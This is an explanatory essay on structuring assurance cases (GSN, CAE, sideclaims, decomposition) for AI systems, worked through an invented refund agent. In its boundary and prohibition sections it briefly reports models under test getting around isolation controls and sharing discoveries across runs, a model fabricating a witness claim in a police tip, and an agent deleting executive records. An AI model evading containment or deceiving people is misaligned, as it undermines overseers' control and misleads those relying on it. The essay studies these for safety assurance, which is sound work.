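# Structuring assurance cases for AI systems whose behaviour is not specified in advance

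## Assurance cases and the notations for writing them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property, such as security or dependability, in a stated context. When the property is safety, the document is called a safety case. The third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), ties both kinds of case to a defined use and environment, so a case for an infusion pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in an ambulance. Older kinds of safety paperwork mostly lack the explicit argument. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why meeting them is enough. An assurance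 case has to include that explanation.

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. By Rushby's account, the industry wrote them for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should have to control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry still worked under an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The inquiry recommended safety cases, the industry adopted them, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though it is unclear from this figure how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Railways, defence and aviation also adopted them, and the reading list in *Annexe 5* of the UK data regulator's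 (ICO's) guidance includes British regulations, standards or official guidance for each of these industries.

The system's developers normally write the case, and independent assessors and certification authorities read it. For AI systems, the ICO adds firms considering buying the system, outside auditors, and the people it makes decisions about, who might get a summary. At AI laboratories, the group of readers can be narrower. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or release. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For training runs, OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would have several senior managers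 read the case, each with a veto, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. All of these readers are inside OpenAI or its foundation, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince an outside authority. The guidelines call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concede that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

In the older industries, work on the case also starts earlier, with the design, and continues until the system is scrapped. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) tend to start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step in showing this.

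### The refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service chat uses a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The shop's software allows the agent only to answer customers, read order records and issue refunds of up to £200.

The agent could harm customers by refusing a refund to someone who is entitled to one, paying a refund to the wrong person, or telling a stranger where a customer lives. It could also lose the firm money by paying people who have no claim to it. The cap applies to each refund separately, so 500 wrong refunds of £200 would still cost the firm £100,000.

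The top-level claim of the agent's assurance case is that "in this deployment the agent does not cause unacceptable loss to customers or the firm". Two terms must be defined before anyone can argue about it. "This deployment" means this shop's chat, one particular version of the model, and the permissions just listed. "Unacceptable" needs a limit. In this example, the firm sets the limit for its own losses at £10,000 a month and has separate written limits for harm to customers.

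### Goal Structuring Notation

Early safety cases were long prose narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to write one for a reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers. They found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative and began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The documents were still hard to read. As late as 1995, a group of reviewers quoted by Rushby reported that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases just to find the argument. Diagrams addressed this problem, and the University of York developed one of the two main notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s.

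Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six basic elements, including goals, strategies and solutions. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, contains one claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report, and contains no claim of its own.

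The other three elements attach to the side of a goal or a strategy. A context gives scope, definitions or a reference to a document. An assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. A justification, an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for stating a claim or choosing a strategy. A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to, so an author who needs it elsewhere has to repeat it.

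Two connectors join all this up. "Supported by" has a solid arrowhead and runs downwards, from a goal to a strategy, another goal or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. "In context of" has a hollow arrowhead and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are illegal, so no goal can end up supporting itself. (Rushby thinks the two arrowheads redundant, since the shape at the far end already tells the reader which connector it is.)

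Under the SCSC standard, an author who draws two goals under a third asserts that the lower two, if true, are sufficient to establish the upper one. A strategy between them explains the assertion without changing it.

In GSN, a fragment of the refund agent's case might go like this:

- Goal G1: In this deployment the agent does not cause unacceptable loss to customers or the firm.
- Context C1, attached to G1: the description of the deployment and the written loss limits.
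- Strategy S1, supporting G1: argument over each of the agent's permitted actions.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The agent can cause loss only by answering customers, reading order records or issuing refunds.
- Justification J1, attached to S1: The shop's software enforces these permissions, so they are a natural place to divide the claim.
- Goal G2, under S1: The agent's answers do not cause unacceptable loss.
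- Goal G3, under S1: The agent's reading of order records does not cause unacceptable loss.
- Goal G4, under S1: The agent's refunds do not cause unacceptable loss.
- Solution Sn1, supporting G4: report on 2,000 simulated refund requests.

G2 and G3 have nothing beneath them yet. In GSN, a small hollow diamond on the lower edge of the box shows that the author has not developed that line of argument.

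### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), comes from Adelard, a British firm associated with City University in London. It has only three basic nodes, defined in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument describes how the author supports a claim, and evidence is a reference to the supporting material. The arrows usually run from the support up to the claim, the opposite direction from GSN's.

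Much depends on the argument node, which is meant to explain why the subclaims support the parent claim. It is often accompanied by a fourth item, the sideclaim (called a side-warrant or side condition in older texts), which states the conditions under which that reasoning is sound. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a stricter kind of assurance case built on CAE, gives an example from software testing. The parent claim is that a test process is sound. The subclaims are that the test oracle (the means of judging whether a test came out right) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software under test is the software the customer will run. All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for a reason nobody listed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a sideclaim that there are no other threats to the soundness of testing. This sideclaim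 needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does.

Here is the refund fragment again, in CAE:

- Claim 1: In this deployment the agent does not cause unacceptable loss to customers or the firm. (The text attached to the claim gives the deployment and the loss limits.)
- Argument: The agent affects customers and the firm through its permitted actions, so the case considers the loss from each action in turn.
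- Sideclaim: The agent can cause loss only through these actions, and losses that are acceptable action by action are also acceptable in total.
- Claim 1.1: The agent's answers do not cause unacceptable loss.
- Claim 1.2: The agent's reading of order records does not cause unacceptable loss.
- Claim 1.3: The agent's refunds do not cause unacceptable loss.
- Evidence for claim 1.3: report on 2,000 simulated refund requests.

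The first half of the sideclaim is assumption A1 from the GSN version, almost word for word. In GSN the author may simply state it, but in CAE, at least as Bloomfield and Rushby use it, it needs support. Here there is a counterexample, because an agent that gets stuck reasoning in circles overnight runs up a computing bill without answering anyone, opening a record or making a refund. The second half of the sideclaim is missing from the GSN version. A careful GSN author could have included it as an assumption or a further goal, but nothing in the notation prompts for it.

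### What each diagram leaves to prose

The two notations overlap enough that software tools can draw cases in either. They differ in which items get a box in the diagram and which go in the accompanying text.

| What the author has to convey | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Goal | Claim |
| The reasoning between claims | Strategy, often only a short label | Argument, ideally with the full reason |
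| A piece of evidence | Solution | Evidence |
| Scope and definitions | Context node | Text attached to the claim |
| A condition on which the reasoning depends | Assumption, without support | Sideclaim, with support of its own |
| The reason for choosing this step | Justification node, optional | Text in or beside the argument node |

GSN displays the scope of a claim prominently in context nodes, while in a CAE diagram the reader has to open the claim and read its details. But the meaning of a context node is not settled. Rushby reports an analysis by Patrick Graydon of NASA, who found several incompatible readings of a node that holds a system description. The choice of reading matters if, for example, the shop using the refund agent switches to a newer version of the model and nobody updates the assurance case. If C1 asserts that the live system matches the description, the case now contains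 a false statement. If C1 only defines the phrase "this deployment", every statement in the case may still be true, but of an agent that is no longer running. Graydon favoured the definitional reading. The 2021 standard still allows both references to documents and explanatory statements as contexts, so it helps to state which reading is intended.

CAE has the advantage over GSN in making reasoning explicit. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals and omit the strategy when it seems obvious. Rushby objects that different readers may then supply different reasons, and he presents CAE as stricter. However, Adelard also treats CAE's argument node as optional, good practice but dispensable where the intended audience understands the approach well. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases because it supports its claim that the system poses no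 risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence alone. Both notations permit such a link, but the criticism is fair, since it is hardly obvious how evidence could establish "no risk" of an attack that nobody has yet seen, and an argument node is the place to explain it.

### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, true subclaims guarantee that the parent claim is true. In an inductive step they only make it likely. Rushby writes the logical form of a step as

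p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

where c is the parent claim and the p's are everything offered in its support, sideclaims included. The step is deductive if there is no possible situation in which all the p's are true and c is false.

Without its sideclaim, the refund fragment fails this test. Suppose wrong refunds cost the firm £6,000 in one month and compensation for misleading answers costs it another £6,000. Each sum is under the £10,000 limit, so claims 1.1 and 1.3 are both true taken separately, but the firm has lost £12,000 and claim 1 is false. The second half of the sideclaim excludes such a month by stipulation. A sturdier repair would give each action its own share of the £10,000, so that if each loss stayed within its share, the total would stay within the limit.

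Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a similar step in a hypothetical case about AI and cyberattacks. Their parent claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency shutdown. These subclaims alone do not establish the seven-day limit, because time could be lost between activities, so they add a sideclaim that the activities follow one another without delay. The parent claim then follows by two simple rules of logic, one that joins the subclaims into a single "and" statement and one that derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A".

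Evidence can support a claim without proving it. If the agent handles all 2,000 simulated refund requests correctly, claim 1.3 becomes more believable, but a real customer may still make a request unlike any the testers thought of. A sideclaim could turn the test report into a proof only by assuming what is in doubt. The people who developed structured safety cases knew this, so they described the whole argument as inductive. But Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong an inductive argument is. He proposes confining the uncertainty to the evidence at the bottom of the argument and making every step above it deductive, though he leaves open whether this is feasible in practice.

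Bloomfield and Rushby turned that idea into a rule, with room for exceptions. Steps may stay inductive while the system is still under development, and they suggest that software tools attach an unsupported "something missing here" sideclaim to each inductive step as a reminder. In their later summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask authors to flag any step that remains inductive and treat it with special care. Core GSN has no symbol to distinguish inductive steps from deductive ones. Its standard describes subgoals as "sufficient", which sounds deductive, but the steps people write are often inductive.

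An author can make any step deductive, however, by adding the sideclaim "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent claim". The step is then exactly as doubtful as before, but the sideclaim states the doubtful assumption explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it with a specific objection (called a defeater).

The same caution applies to the diagrams as a whole. A well-formed diagram shows how an argument is laid out, but not whether the argument is sound, which would take true premises and steps that hold. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and that the reader has to judge whether the top claim has enough support. The rules of the notation govern which shapes may connect to which, so the diagram would still be legal GSN if the shop put its marketing brochure in the circle under G4.

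Subtler errors also go undetected. Barrett and colleagues warn that neither CAE nor simple rules of inference will stop an author from assuming the conclusion among the premises or using one word in two senses. The word "customer" could easily have two senses in the refund agent's assurance case. In the test report, it may mean the person who placed the order, because the testers wrote the simulated requests that way, but in claim 1.3, which is about real refunds, it means whoever is typing into the chat.

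## What "not specified in advance" means for an AI system

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers usually specify what the program must do with each input before they write it. Much of the assurance case then consists of showing that the finished program meets the specification. Nobody wrote such a specification for the language model inside the refund agent. Its developer trained it on text and on examples of good conduct, and the developer and the shop found out afterwards how it behaves.

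"Not specified in advance" is a loose phrase for this, because it covers four conditions that people often run together:

- Missing specification: nobody can write down the correct output for every input.
- Open environment: nobody can list the situations the system will meet.
- Opaque mechanism: engineers cannot work out the behaviour from the design.
- Later change: the behaviour changes after the assessment, through updates, new prompts or new tools.

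A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), published by Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly uses separate headings for data-driven behaviour, unexpected behaviour and differences in lifecycle. The table below applies the four conditions to the refund agent and three other systems: the conventional software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, and a general-purpose chatbot.

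| | Flight controller | Pedestrian detector | Chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | No | Yes, though people can usually judge a single image | Yes, and people disagree about single answers | Yes for its answers, no for the size of a refund |
| Open environment | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes for what customers type, no for what the agent may do |
| Opaque mechanism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for the model, no for the payment software |
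| Later change | Only through recertification | Only if the maker updates it | Yes, often without notice | Yes, unless the shop fixes the version, prompt and tools |

### Missing specifications and open environments

A flight controller can have a complete specification because it has few inputs. It receives numbers such as airspeed, altitude and the position of the pilot's stick, and control engineers can write equations that give an output for every combination within a stated range. A pedestrian detector receives millions of pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out pedestrians from pixels, so even a more diligent author could not have written a complete specification. Developers use neural networks for such tasks because, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, networks do not need an explicit specification and therefore suit problems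 that people cannot specify in detail.

Still, a person looking at a street photograph can nearly always tell whether it contains a pedestrian, so the maker can label photographs and count the detector's mistakes. This works less well for a chatbot, because two competent people may disagree about whether a piece of medical advice was too cautious. Chatbot developers write long documents about how their models should behave. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* describes this as a large part of safety work on current chatbots, and adds that the documents grow as the models become more capable. These documents rule out some answers and set priorities among others, but they do not give the correct output for every input.

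The open environment is a separate problem. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes road situations as an open "long tail", with a modest number of common situations and an endless supply of rare ones, including new ones that arise as the world changes. Car makers usually respond to each newly found gap by adding a function to handle it, which makes the car more complicated and less flexible and still leaves other situations unhandled. Readable code would not help much, because a hand-written driving program would have to cope with the same streets. *Safe AI* (2022) likewise treats the unpredictability of the surroundings as independent of the AI technique used.

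### Opaque mechanisms and later changes

An engineer can trace a line of flight-control code back to the requirement behind it. Training a neural network sets millions or billions of numbers, and no individual number can be traced to a requirement. This opacity is manageable when there is a specification to check against. If a network were trained to imitate a flight controller, for example, its engineers could compare any of its outputs with the original equations. The problem is much worse without a specification, because only testing is left to show what the system does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) regards testing alone as insufficient for systems that pose significant risks.

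A later change to an AI system can invalidate an assessment that was correct when it was signed. In *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, Wee imagines a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. At first, it checks a live register before each order. An update meant to reduce delays makes it rely instead on the approval status stored when the supplier joined, and the update passes technical review. A supplier later fails its checks and leaves the register, but the agent still sends it a £40,000 order. The account and spending limit had not changed, but the update had removed the live check that justified them.

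A firm can prevent some of this by freezing the model version, but that does not address the other three conditions. The system's behaviour may also still change when the model is frozen. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* notes that agents assemble their working context as they run, from retrieved documents, memory and tool responses. If the refund agent reads notes that staff add to order records, a careless note can change what the agent does the next day.

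### What machine learning does to the assurance principles

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines what is missing from the assurance of autonomous AI systems compared with conventional ones. Burton uses four principles of software safety assurance: developers define the safety requirements, keep their intent while breaking them down into more detailed ones, show that the software satisfies them, and find and mitigate hazardous behaviour. Machine learning makes all four harder to follow, for different reasons.

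Requirements are hard to define when the specification is missing and the environment is open. "Detect every pedestrian" is useless as a requirement because no detector meets it. A realistic requirement must specify how many misses are tolerable, at what distance, in what light and over how many consecutive images. *Safe AI* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the functionality people intend and the functionality they specify. It gives three causes: unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. The last cause applies to the refund agent. A human clerk might well accept a suit returned two days late by a customer whose father had just died, though no refund policy mentions bereavement. When the semantic gap is wide, readers of the assurance case also cannot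 be confident that its statements reflect how safe the system is.

The principle of keeping intent intact is weakened most. In conventional development, "the aircraft must not stall" becomes a limit on the wing's angle to the airflow, and that limit becomes a few lines of code. A reviewer can compare each level with the one above. In machine learning, a reviewer can trace the requirement only as far as the training data. Developers express the requirement through examples and a training objective, and the resulting network contains no detailed requirements to check. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls the resulting mismatch between intention and implementation inevitable. For example, if the customers who deserved refunds in the refund agent's training examples also happened to quote their order numbers, the examples would fit "pay people who are entitled"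 and "pay people who quote an order number" equally well, without anyone having chosen between the two rules.

Developers can still show that a system satisfies a requirement if the requirement is precise. For example, they can measure a detector's miss rate on 100,000 labelled photographs, although its miss rate on real streets may differ.

Finding hazardous behaviour is harder. Engineers traditionally ask how each part could fail, such as a valve sticking or a sensor going dead, but a language model can tell a stranger where a customer lives without any part having broken. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) warns that a safety function that adapts to its situation can act exactly as specified and still be unsafe in an unforeseen edge case.

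None of this shows that the principles are wrong. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that developers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Burton and colleagues say more cautiously that their extensions to conventional assurance, used together, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. Under both positions, the principles still apply fully to the conventional parts of a system, which in the refund agent include the software that moves the money.

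### Capabilities that developers discover after training

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies to build templates for AI safety cases, draws a sharper contrast with the older industries. In its account of classical engineering, designers work to precise specifications and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Analysts find the hazards by systematic methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The safety argument then has to show that the system behaves as specified and that the analysis covered all the hazards. Once assessors accept the argument, it mostly stands until the design changes.

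A generative AI model is trained on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text. This objective does not specify which tasks the model will be able to handle, so the developer has to find out by testing whether it can deal with refunds, persuasion or computer viruses. Greater scale, further training or access to tools can bring out abilities that appear in no requirement, and an assessor who finds one may be unable to trace it to a design decision.

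Lee and colleagues add that prompts, retrieved documents and tools shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. The shop did not build its model, and a safety report from the supplier would therefore not cover the refund agent, which has the shop's own prompt and access to its order records. They also note that where there is no agreed right answer, evaluators compare the system with existing people or systems that nobody ever certified. The shop might claim that the agent pays no more wrong refunds than its human staff did, but this claim means very little if the shop never counted the staff's mistakes.

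This contrast overstates how predictable classical systems are. Real aircraft and power stations have worn parts, operators who improvise and hazards that the analysts missed. Lee and colleagues concede that older safety cases already deal with probabilistic risk, human control and gradual drift. They say the difference is in the "locus and timing" of the uncertainty, because much more of it is still unresolved once an AI system exists. This narrower claim is convincing. Their suggestion that an argument's credibility depends on its capacity to evolve, and not on being exhaustive once, is harder to accept. Quick revision limits how long a mistake in the case lasts, but it doesn't help the shop decide whether to switch the agent on tomorrow morning.

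### Where the system ends and what it is for

Problems may arise before anyone writes a requirement. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) starts with the first steps of ordinary safety assurance. The designer draws a system boundary that separates what the designer is responsible for from the environment. Drawing it too tightly leaves nobody responsible for some risks, while drawing it too widely makes the designer responsible for things nobody can control. The safety claim then applies only under stated environmental conditions (the operational design domain) and usually only to intended use, which excludes deliberate abuse.

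Long argues that these moves immediately raise unsolved scientific problems when applied to a highly capable AI system. The problems belong to agent foundations, a research field that studies what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. Long is a doctoral student among the safety researchers at the University of York. Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, want AI developers to adopt more of classical safety practice, but Long thinks it is unclear how anyone would apply it to advanced systems, or whether it would work.

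An incident at OpenAI, which the company disclosed in July 2026, illustrates the boundary problem. Models under test got around the controls meant to isolate them and shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether the agent in this incident was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole communicating cluster. Each answer means a different fix for the developer. An assessor who had drawn the boundary around a single run would have missed a strategy that persisted across several. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a related concern in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), that AI developers draw system boundaries too narrowly in their safety frameworks.

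Intended use is hard to define for a different reason. Byrnes once worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built sensors and missile guidance systems. Everyone knew that each subsystem had to output a certain measurement every so many milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift. Byrnes compares this with a future AI that founds and runs companies by itself. Nobody could say what it should be doing on a given day, and that is why it would be valuable. Its intended use amounts to "make money", which excludes hardly anything. Distinguishing intended use from abuse also assumes that harmful purposes come from users, but an agent that chooses its own means can do something harmful that no user asked for.

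How far Long's argument applies depends on how freely the agent can act. The refund agent can affect the world only through the chat, the records database and the payment software, and that boundary holds however theory ends up defining an agent. Some questions remain, such as whether the system includes the supplier who can replace the model, but a contract and a design meeting can settle them. An agent that can write programs and reach other machines has no such fixed boundary. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which calls for direct limits on AI progress, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Because this claim is about dangerous models, it does not count against a case for a narrow agent whose permissions keep the possible damage small.

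### Saying only what must not happen

Safety never required a full specification, which would define the acceptable outputs for every input, and this is a good reply to most of these difficulties. It is enough to prohibit certain outcomes and show in the assurance case that the system does not reach them, or does so rarely enough. For example, we can know that an answer to a customer's question should not contain another customer's address without knowing the best answer. One commenter on Byrnes's post appeals to the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start from the unwanted outcomes and the system states that make them possible. Another observes that the law already describes what people may not do.

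Byrnes anticipated this objection and answered that engineers have no idea how to get the deep understanding they would need for "don't break the law" either. That is true of only some prohibitions.

"The agent never issues a refund above £200" is one of the others. Whether a refund breaks this rule depends only on its amount, which the payment software has before any money leaves, so the software can refuse larger refunds. The check works however opaque the model is, whatever customers type, and even if the supplier replaces the model overnight, because nothing in the model affects it. But the rule has to be in the payment software. An instruction in the prompt to stay under £200 is much weaker support because, as Solicitors Journal puts it, language models interpret instructions and do not execute them as fixed rules.

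But the cap applies to each refund separately, so three refunds of £200 on one £600 order obey the rule. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the general problem that permissions apply to single operations but harm builds up over many. Huang's main example is a coding agent that deleted 1,206 records of company executives through a series of steps, each plausible on its own. A new tool can create another gap. If the shop later lets the agent issue store credit, the agent can give away £500 without issuing any refund. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, can hide such gaps, because a proof may be sound while the requirement or the model of the deployment is wrong. The shop can close these particular gaps with limits per order and per month that count every form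 of payment, which are again rules about numbers the software already holds.

Other prohibitions combine to form a full specification. An agent can obey "never pay a refund to someone who is not entitled to it" by never paying anyone. But the shop also lists wrongful refusals as a harm, so the case also needs "never refuse a refund to someone who is entitled to it". Together, the two prohibitions determine the correct decision for every request.

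The rule "the agent never misleads a customer" fails differently. Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle can go back, and the agent replies that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The reply is true, but it is misleading if the kettle is faulty and six weeks old, because UK consumer law gives buyers of faulty goods remedies well after 30 days and this customer may now give up. To recognise the harm, an assessor has to know the state of the kettle, the law, and what the customer is likely to conclude. People may also disagree about what the rule means. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes the risk that a system conforms to one interpretation of an imprecise requirement while the regulator holds another. A shop that had tested only for false statements would have this problem if its regulator also counted omissions.

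Replacing the open prohibition with a list of specific ones can miss actions that nobody anticipated. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a police tip form, claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description, and submitted the form. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Nobody had told the model not to submit forms, a rule that a program could easily have enforced if anyone had thought of it. "Do not deceive anyone" would have covered the case, but no simple program could have enforced it.

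The shop can reduce how much of the problem needs judgement. Ordinary software could add an approved paragraph on faulty goods to every reply to a question about returns, so the kettle's owner would see it whatever the agent wrote. The agent would still write the rest of the reply, and the shop has no program that can check whether those sentences break its prohibition.

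## When a set of subclaims supports the claim above it

Where no program can check a rule directly, an assurance case has to reach it through smaller claims that evidence can settle. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases to find the kinds of step that authors use for this. From the analysis they derived a small set of standard steps for CAE, which they call building blocks. The refund agent's case could use all five:

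- Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition. "The agent does not cause unacceptable loss to the firm" becomes "the agent costs the firm at most £10,000 a month".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. "The live agent reads order records correctly" becomes "the copy in the test laboratory reads order records correctly".
- Decomposition divides some aspect of a claim. "The agent decides refund requests correctly" becomes "the agent pays every customer who is entitled to a refund" and "the agent pays nobody else".
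- Calculation (or proof) derives a value from other values. "Wrong refunds cost at most £6,000 a month" follows from "the agent issues at most 3,000 refunds a month", "at most 1% of them are wrong" and the £200 cap.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence that supports it directly. The test report supports "the agent handled all 2,000 simulated refund requests correctly".

The claim in the last example deliberately states only what the evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this a measured claim. A substitution above it then yields a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system. The earlier CAE fragment for the refund agent combined these steps by putting the test report directly under a claim about losses, so a sceptical reader could not tell whether to question the report or its relevance.

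The blocks come from existing cases, so they describe how people have argued about mostly conventional systems. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues drafted an outline case for an experimental self-driving vehicle and were not sure the blocks would be enough for systems built on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth block, which negates a claim.

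### The logical form of a decomposition

Rushby's formula for a reasoning step counts the sideclaim among the premises p₁ to pₙ. With the sideclaim taken out as s, and the p's left for the subclaims alone, a decomposition of the parent claim c has the form

s IMPLIES ((p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ) IMPLIES c)

In words, if the sideclaim holds, then the subclaims together imply the parent claim. The two formulas are logically equivalent. Bloomfield and Rushby state the sideclaim separately because the conditions on a piece of reasoning are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers examine those conditions more carefully when they stand alone.

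If a subclaim turns out to be false, the parent claim loses its support but may still be true. Suppose the shop allots £6,000 of the £10,000 limit to wrong refunds, and they cost £6,500 in a month when nothing else goes wrong. The subclaim about refunds is false, but the total is still within the £10,000 limit.

Some decompositions need no sideclaim. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, split "event a precedes event b" into "a precedes c" and "c precedes b". If the refund agent always checks a customer's identity before opening the order record, and always opens the record before issuing a refund, then it always checks identity before issuing a refund. This step is valid for both trained and hand-written systems because it depends only on the meaning of "before". Evidence must establish whether the agent actually checks identity first.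 Murphy et al. treat the two matters separately, defining a case as supported if every item of evidence is adequate for its goal and every strategy is sound.

*PLACIDUS* (2024), which interprets GSN strategies in the same logical way, gives a more demanding example based on model checking, in which a program searches the states of a mathematical model for violations of a property. Four subgoals support the parent goal: the mathematical model represents the system, the specification correctly expresses the property, the search found no violations, and the checking procedure is sound. The third subgoal reports the result, and the other three make it relevant to the parent goal. Engineers could probably support all four for the shop's payment software, but for the language model they would have no faithful mathematical model to search.

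### What a claim can be split over

An author can split a claim over almost anything that has parts. These are the usual choices:

| Split over | Possible subclaims for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Properties | It pays correctly; it keeps customers' data private |
| Components | The language model, the order database and the payment software each do their part |
| Functions | Answering, reading records and issuing refunds each stay within their share of the loss limit |
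| Hazards | The case deals with impostors, with misleading answers and with duplicate refunds |
| Operating conditions | The agent is safe on ordinary days, during sales and when the database is offline |
| Stages of life | The agent is safe at launch, during updates and while the shop is withdrawing it |

Authors also mix these. *Practically Formal Development and Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Safety-Critical Systems* (Wassyng, 2019) shows a template for driver-assistance systems with six subclaims under one parent. They concern the safety concept, the implementation, production and maintenance, configuration management, change management, and the assumptions about drivers and surroundings. No single principle generates this list, so it is hard to tell from the list alone whether anything is missing. Part of the justification given for it is that it covers the main premises of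 ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

### Three ways for a split to fail

A parent claim can be false even when every subclaim is true. The parent may cover a situation that no subclaim covers. The subclaims may cover each part separately, while the harm comes from several parts together. Or a word may change meaning between claims, so that the subclaims only seem to be about the parent's subject.

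A valid split therefore has to meet three conditions: the subclaims cover everything the parent claim asserts, no harm arises only from their combination, and each term keeps the same meaning throughout. Each condition can fail while the other two hold. In their *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby express the first two as requirements that the enumeration be complete and that the claim distribute over its elements. Anyone who writes the argument as a logical formula already assumes the third.

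Subclaims can all be true and still fail to support the parent claim if they leave out a case that it covers. Suppose the parent claim is that an agent never refunds an order that has already been refunded. One subclaim is that this holds while the order database is up to date, and the other is that it holds while the database is offline. Both are true, but neither covers the case where the database is online with data that is a day old. The agent could then repeat a refund that a member of staff issued the day before.

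A parent claim can be false even when every subclaim is true, because of how the parts combine. Suppose the parent claim is that no conversation with the agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger. The author splits the conversation into replies and shows that no single reply reveals an address. The subclaims cover every reply and use "address" in the same sense, but a stranger can still get the town from one reply, the street from another and the house number from a third.

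Subclaims must use terms in the same sense as the parent claim. Suppose the parent claim is that customers receive their refunds within five days of asking. One subclaim is that the agent approves valid requests within one day, and the other is that the payment software pays within four days of approval. If those four days are working days but the parent claim means calendar days, the subclaims can be true while the parent claim is false. A customer who asks on a Wednesday and is approved on Thursday may not be paid until the following Wednesday, seven days after asking.

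Coverage is probably the condition most visibly neglected in published safety arguments. In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Cassano and Maibaum quote a familiar pattern, "All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe", and ask when such an argument is properly formulated. This argument lacks the premise that the analysts identified every hazard.

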